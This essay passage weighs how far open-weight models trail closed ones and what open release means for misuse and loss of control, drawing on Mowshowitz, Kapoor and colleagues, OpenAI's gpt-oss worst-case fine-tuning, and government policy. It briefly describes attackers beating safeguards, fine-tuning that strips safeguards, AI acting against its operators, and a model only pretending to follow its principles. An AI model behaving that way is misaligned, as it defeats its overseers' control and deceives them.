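The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
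| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

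Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up slightly from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its method favors open models. It recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

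The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and has found longer lags. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It also found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

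Part of the disagreement is about which tests to trust. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models harder for the public tests, and notes that closed companies don't always release their best models, which hides some of their lead. Both effects make the true gap larger than the usual figures, so the four-month estimate is probably too low.

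The gap in ability between open and closed models has shrunk considerably since the memo. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 was 22 points ahead of Falcon-40B, a large open-weight model released three weeks after the leak. In early 2026 the average gap was 8 points. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who followed the Arena ratings over the same years, found that closed models had an enormous lead in 2023, that ratings were close for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1, and that new closed models pulled ahead in 2026. Arena ratings depend on users' preferences, so close ratings may partly reflect similar style.

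### Did people pay for the better model?

Sernau had expected customers to leave once free models were comparable, and by 2026 they nearly were. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index, at 60% of the price. (The weights are free, but few people own a machine that can run such a model, so most users of open models pay somebody too.)

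Customers kept paying for closed models anyway. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis, which had published the memo, estimated Anthropic's sales at over $65 billion a year. It also wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's growth. If so, the real test of Sernau's prediction began only in the summer of 2026.

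But high sales don't prove that a company has a moat, because a moat is supposed to protect profits. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's revenue quadrupled in 2022 while its losses doubled to $540 million.

People pay for a slightly better model, as Mowshowitz said he would. But a company can hold a lead of three to eight months only while it keeps paying to develop the next model.

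## What open weights meant for safety

Mowshowitz was relieved to find the memo unconvincing, because he thought the lead of a few companies protected safety as well as their profits. If Sernau was right, he wrote in *AI #11*, "we live in a highly doomed world".

Mowshowitz thought open weights would worsen two dangers, misuse and loss of control. He was thinking mainly of future systems capable of killing everyone. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon. In loss of control, the system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and they can't stop it. Alignment is the work of preventing this by getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

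Mowshowitz thought safety measures could still be imposed only because training runs were large and a few labs were ahead. Open development would end both conditions. Nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, and among very many developers the least careful will move fastest. He concluded that open development could kill everyone even if alignment turns out to be easy, because a safety method doesn't help when somebody chooses not to use it.

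### Is control a fiction?

A large training run needs thousands of processors for months, so a government can find it and set conditions on it. Labs with a lead have time to test a system before others can build one like it. Mowshowitz thought a race between three labs, or between two countries with five labs, could still end in cooperation. If these points of control were lost, he could think of few options except shutting down the internet, destroying the world's AI processors, or hoping that alignment would require no sacrifices and happen by coincidence.

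In the memo, Sernau called companies' control over the use of their models "a fiction" because free alternatives existed. He said outsiders had "obviated" the problem of responsible release rather than solved it, and pointed to websites full of image models with no restrictions.

He was right about anything a free model can do. But a company still controls access to abilities that only its own model has, until an open model catches up three to eight months later.

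Control over closed models is also imperfect. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) found that skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The company can still close the attacker's account and fix the weakness. Thieves can also steal the weights. *AI #11* quotes Robert Wiblin, who thought that if China was the first to deploy a dangerously advanced model, it would most likely be one that hackers had stolen from an American lab. Another user thought it more likely that an employee would copy the model onto a thumb drive. By 2026, Chinese companies were training strong models themselves and giving away the weights.

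Those models support Mowshowitz's view that governments can still intervene at the training stage, because they came from a few companies that could afford large training runs. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that publication is too late to intervene, because developers lose control at that moment, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

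### No recall, and many developers

*AI #11* took much of the rest of the argument from Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, who wrote that models built in the open "can never be recalled". Supporters of open weights accept this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop offering a model for download but can't revoke existing copies, which users can pass on. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

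Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. This is a good reason to wait when the risk is unclear, although waiting means going without the benefits of release. The framework is notable because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models itself.

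Ladish also wrote that if a hundred thousand people build AI systems, "the least cautious ones will go fastest". He thought this was harmless fun while they were building chatbots, but not once systems could improve themselves and carry out complex strategies. A simple model shows why the number of developers matters so much. Suppose that each of n developers has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

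1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic failure, the total risk is 0.005% with five labs and 63% with 100,000 developers. The calculation assumes that every developer has a system capable of catastrophe and that nobody can contain the damage from a single failure, neither of which was true of 2023 models.

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk, objected to calling open release "democratization". He argued that giving everyone a doomsday device is undemocratic because it leaves humanity at the mercy of a single misanthrope. Rob Bensinger replied that being undemocratic is not the main problem with killing everyone.

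Chris Leong responded to the memo on the forum LessWrong the day it leaked. Leong feared that outsiders' fast experiments and small, carefully chosen datasets would spread dangerous abilities widely, and that Google would speed up AI progress if it took Sernau's advice. Leong thought people worried about AI had focused too much on the big companies and neglected open development. One commenter doubted the first fear, arguing that the abilities that matter for human extinction probably depend on the quality of the base model. The Berkeley experiment with imitation soon gave that objection some support.

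Leong suggested making developers liable for misuse of their models. A commenter replied that American law treats code as speech, and that many people who train models at home are anonymous or have no assets worth suing for. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is still unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

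Other commenters thought having many developers was an advantage, because millions of people could now study how models fail, and many different AIs could prevent any one of them, or its owner, from becoming too powerful. Sceptics answered that most of these people were making models more capable and few were working on alignment. One sceptic also argued that attack is easier than defence: an intruder needs only one security hole, and causing a pandemic is easier than stopping one. If that is true of AI in general, many careful developers can't make up for one reckless one. But if defenders can contain the damage, the 63% in the example matters much less.

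### Competition and concentrated power

Luke Hogg and Shoshana Weissmann, who write about technology policy, welcomed the memo. Hogg was glad that the big technology companies were losing their moats. Weissmann didn't care which companies won and wanted rules that let them "form, rise, die, be out-competed". Mowshowitz agreed that openness would produce this kind of competition, and would normally have favoured it. But competition makes AI more capable faster, which he wanted to avoid, and he thought the moats were quite likely "the thing keeping us alive".

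Kapoor and colleagues give a stronger argument for openness. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say or do, even if much of society comes to depend on it. With open weights, other people can make different choices. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which some safety work requires, and repeat experiments after a company would have retired a closed model. Products built on a single closed model may also all fail in the same way.

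They acknowledge that weights without the training data are not enough for some research, and that open models do little about the concentrated market for AI chips. But their point about power shows a gap in Mowshowitz's argument. He hoped that a few labs would behave reasonably, but his passage on open development doesn't consider what happens if those labs abuse their position.

### The White House and Claude's constitution

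In sections of *AI #11* that aren't about the memo, Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the people leading AI development and by those supposed to oversee them. In early May 2023, the heads of several AI companies met at the White House. President Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Mowshowitz liked the 19-second speech and noted that Biden then left the room.

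The White House announced $140 million for research on responsible AI, draft rules for the government's own use of AI, and a public evaluation of models from seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz expected little from the money and nothing from the draft rules. He was glad the evaluation would establish the idea of testing models, but thought it would test them on the wrong questions. Some critics suspected the companies of seeking rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz answered that he would love it if anyone involved knew exactly what they were doing, even if their intentions were awful. He thought adopting only the policies people then considered clearly feasible would probably end in human extinction.

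Anthropic had just published the "constitution" of its chatbot Claude, a list of written principles. Developers usually train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Under Anthropic's method, the model criticises its own answers against the principles, and these criticisms guide further training. The sources of the principles included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's researchers. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the written principles made the model's values easier to discuss because anyone could read them, whereas values taken from human raters depend on who the raters are.

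Mowshowitz wrote that the approach "cannot possibly work when it most matters". He didn't explain why, but a model that misunderstands a principle, or only pretends to follow it, is a poor judge of its own answers, and people find this harder to notice as the model becomes more capable. He also found the principles contradictory and expected them to make Claude unhelpful. He did accept that self-criticism could save an enormous amount of human work and might deserve a place in a short-term plan. The writer Scott Alexander, whose review he cited, thought the approach was progress but still far from a method that would work when it mattered most.

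If Mowshowitz was right about the constitution, closed weights give people time to find the better method they still need, but don't make a dangerous model safe.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An accurate answer about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are in an encyclopaedia. Their test has six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the assumptions. They found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard.

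The marginal risk of open weights depends on the kind of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for programs that search software for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, the images had already harmed people, and good defences were hard to find.

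The test is a good answer to vague warnings about misuse but a poor one to Mowshowitz's main fear, because the paper sets aside what it calls "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That describes the evidence fairly, but Mowshowitz's argument is about systems more capable than any yet studied. Kapoor and colleagues add that their method doesn't account for unknown risks or weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle by itself whether to release a model.

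The test has another weakness when developers apply it one after another. A model that is only slightly more dangerous than the best open model adds little risk, but it then becomes the baseline for the next one. Without a fixed limit, the total increase may be large after ten such releases, even though every developer passed the test.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used OpenAI's own training tools and assumed an expert attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what it can do after someone has altered it.

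The fixed limit was OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model didn't reach that level. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was also below High, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

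gpt-oss added a little to what other open models could already do. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored about as well as the altered gpt-oss, though the altered gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated the difference, because they hadn't altered the rival models in the same way. More seriously, they could only try the methods of 2025, while attackers can keep working on the published weights for years. They also didn't test self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks and the one closest to Mowshowitz's fears, because they thought the model was far below the High level.

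### What governments decided

The American government had adopted marginal risk as its standard a year earlier. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) advised against restricting the open models then available. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set warning thresholds, and restrict access to weights later if the evidence justified it. The law firm Akin Gump, in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), notes that the agency based this conclusion on the added risk of open weights rather than the risks of AI in general. The agency admitted that it had "relatively little insight" into future open models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Mowshowitz was worried about those future models. Monitoring is a sensible policy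 if the warning comes before a dangerous model is released, since monitoring can't undo the release.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free licence from preparing the technical documents it requires of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open models lose this exemption if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that number of operations, which puts it below the automatic limit. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month. Restricting an open model can stop companies from selling it but can't delete existing copies.

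The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains arguments for and against open weights. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite the report for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk.

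China's policy on open-weight models matters more than it did in 2023, since most of the strongest open models now come from there. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some observers concluded that China had settled the question when Xi Jinping called for openness and cooperation in AI in July 2026, but Webster points out that the same speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

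This weakens the case for an American ban, which would leave Chinese models available everywhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes legal protection, called a "safe harbor", for developers who publish weights. Mowshowitz wanted people to stop publishing weights, so neither proposal would have satisfied him.

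In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues ask developers to be stricter with open models before release, because most of the safeguards a company can add afterwards won't be available. The framework is voluntary, but it applies while the developer still has a choice.

### A biology trial and a restricted model

The best experiment on biological misuse supports the view that the added risk has been small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its models from that summer, as High in biology, a precaution that went beyond any effect the trial could detect.

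A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models that came later. It also provides little evidence about hacking, because an AI agent can carry out much of a computer attack itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding them.

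The restriction is a good example of a lead working as Mowshowitz had hoped. Kapoor and colleagues had called the risk from automated searches for security holes low, assuming that defenders would still have better tools than attackers. Anthropic made sure of that for a while. If it had published the weights, attackers would have had the model the same day. The drawback was that one company decided whose software to protect first, which is the kind of power that supporters of open weights object to.

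According to Hedlin, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Anthropic had already released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.
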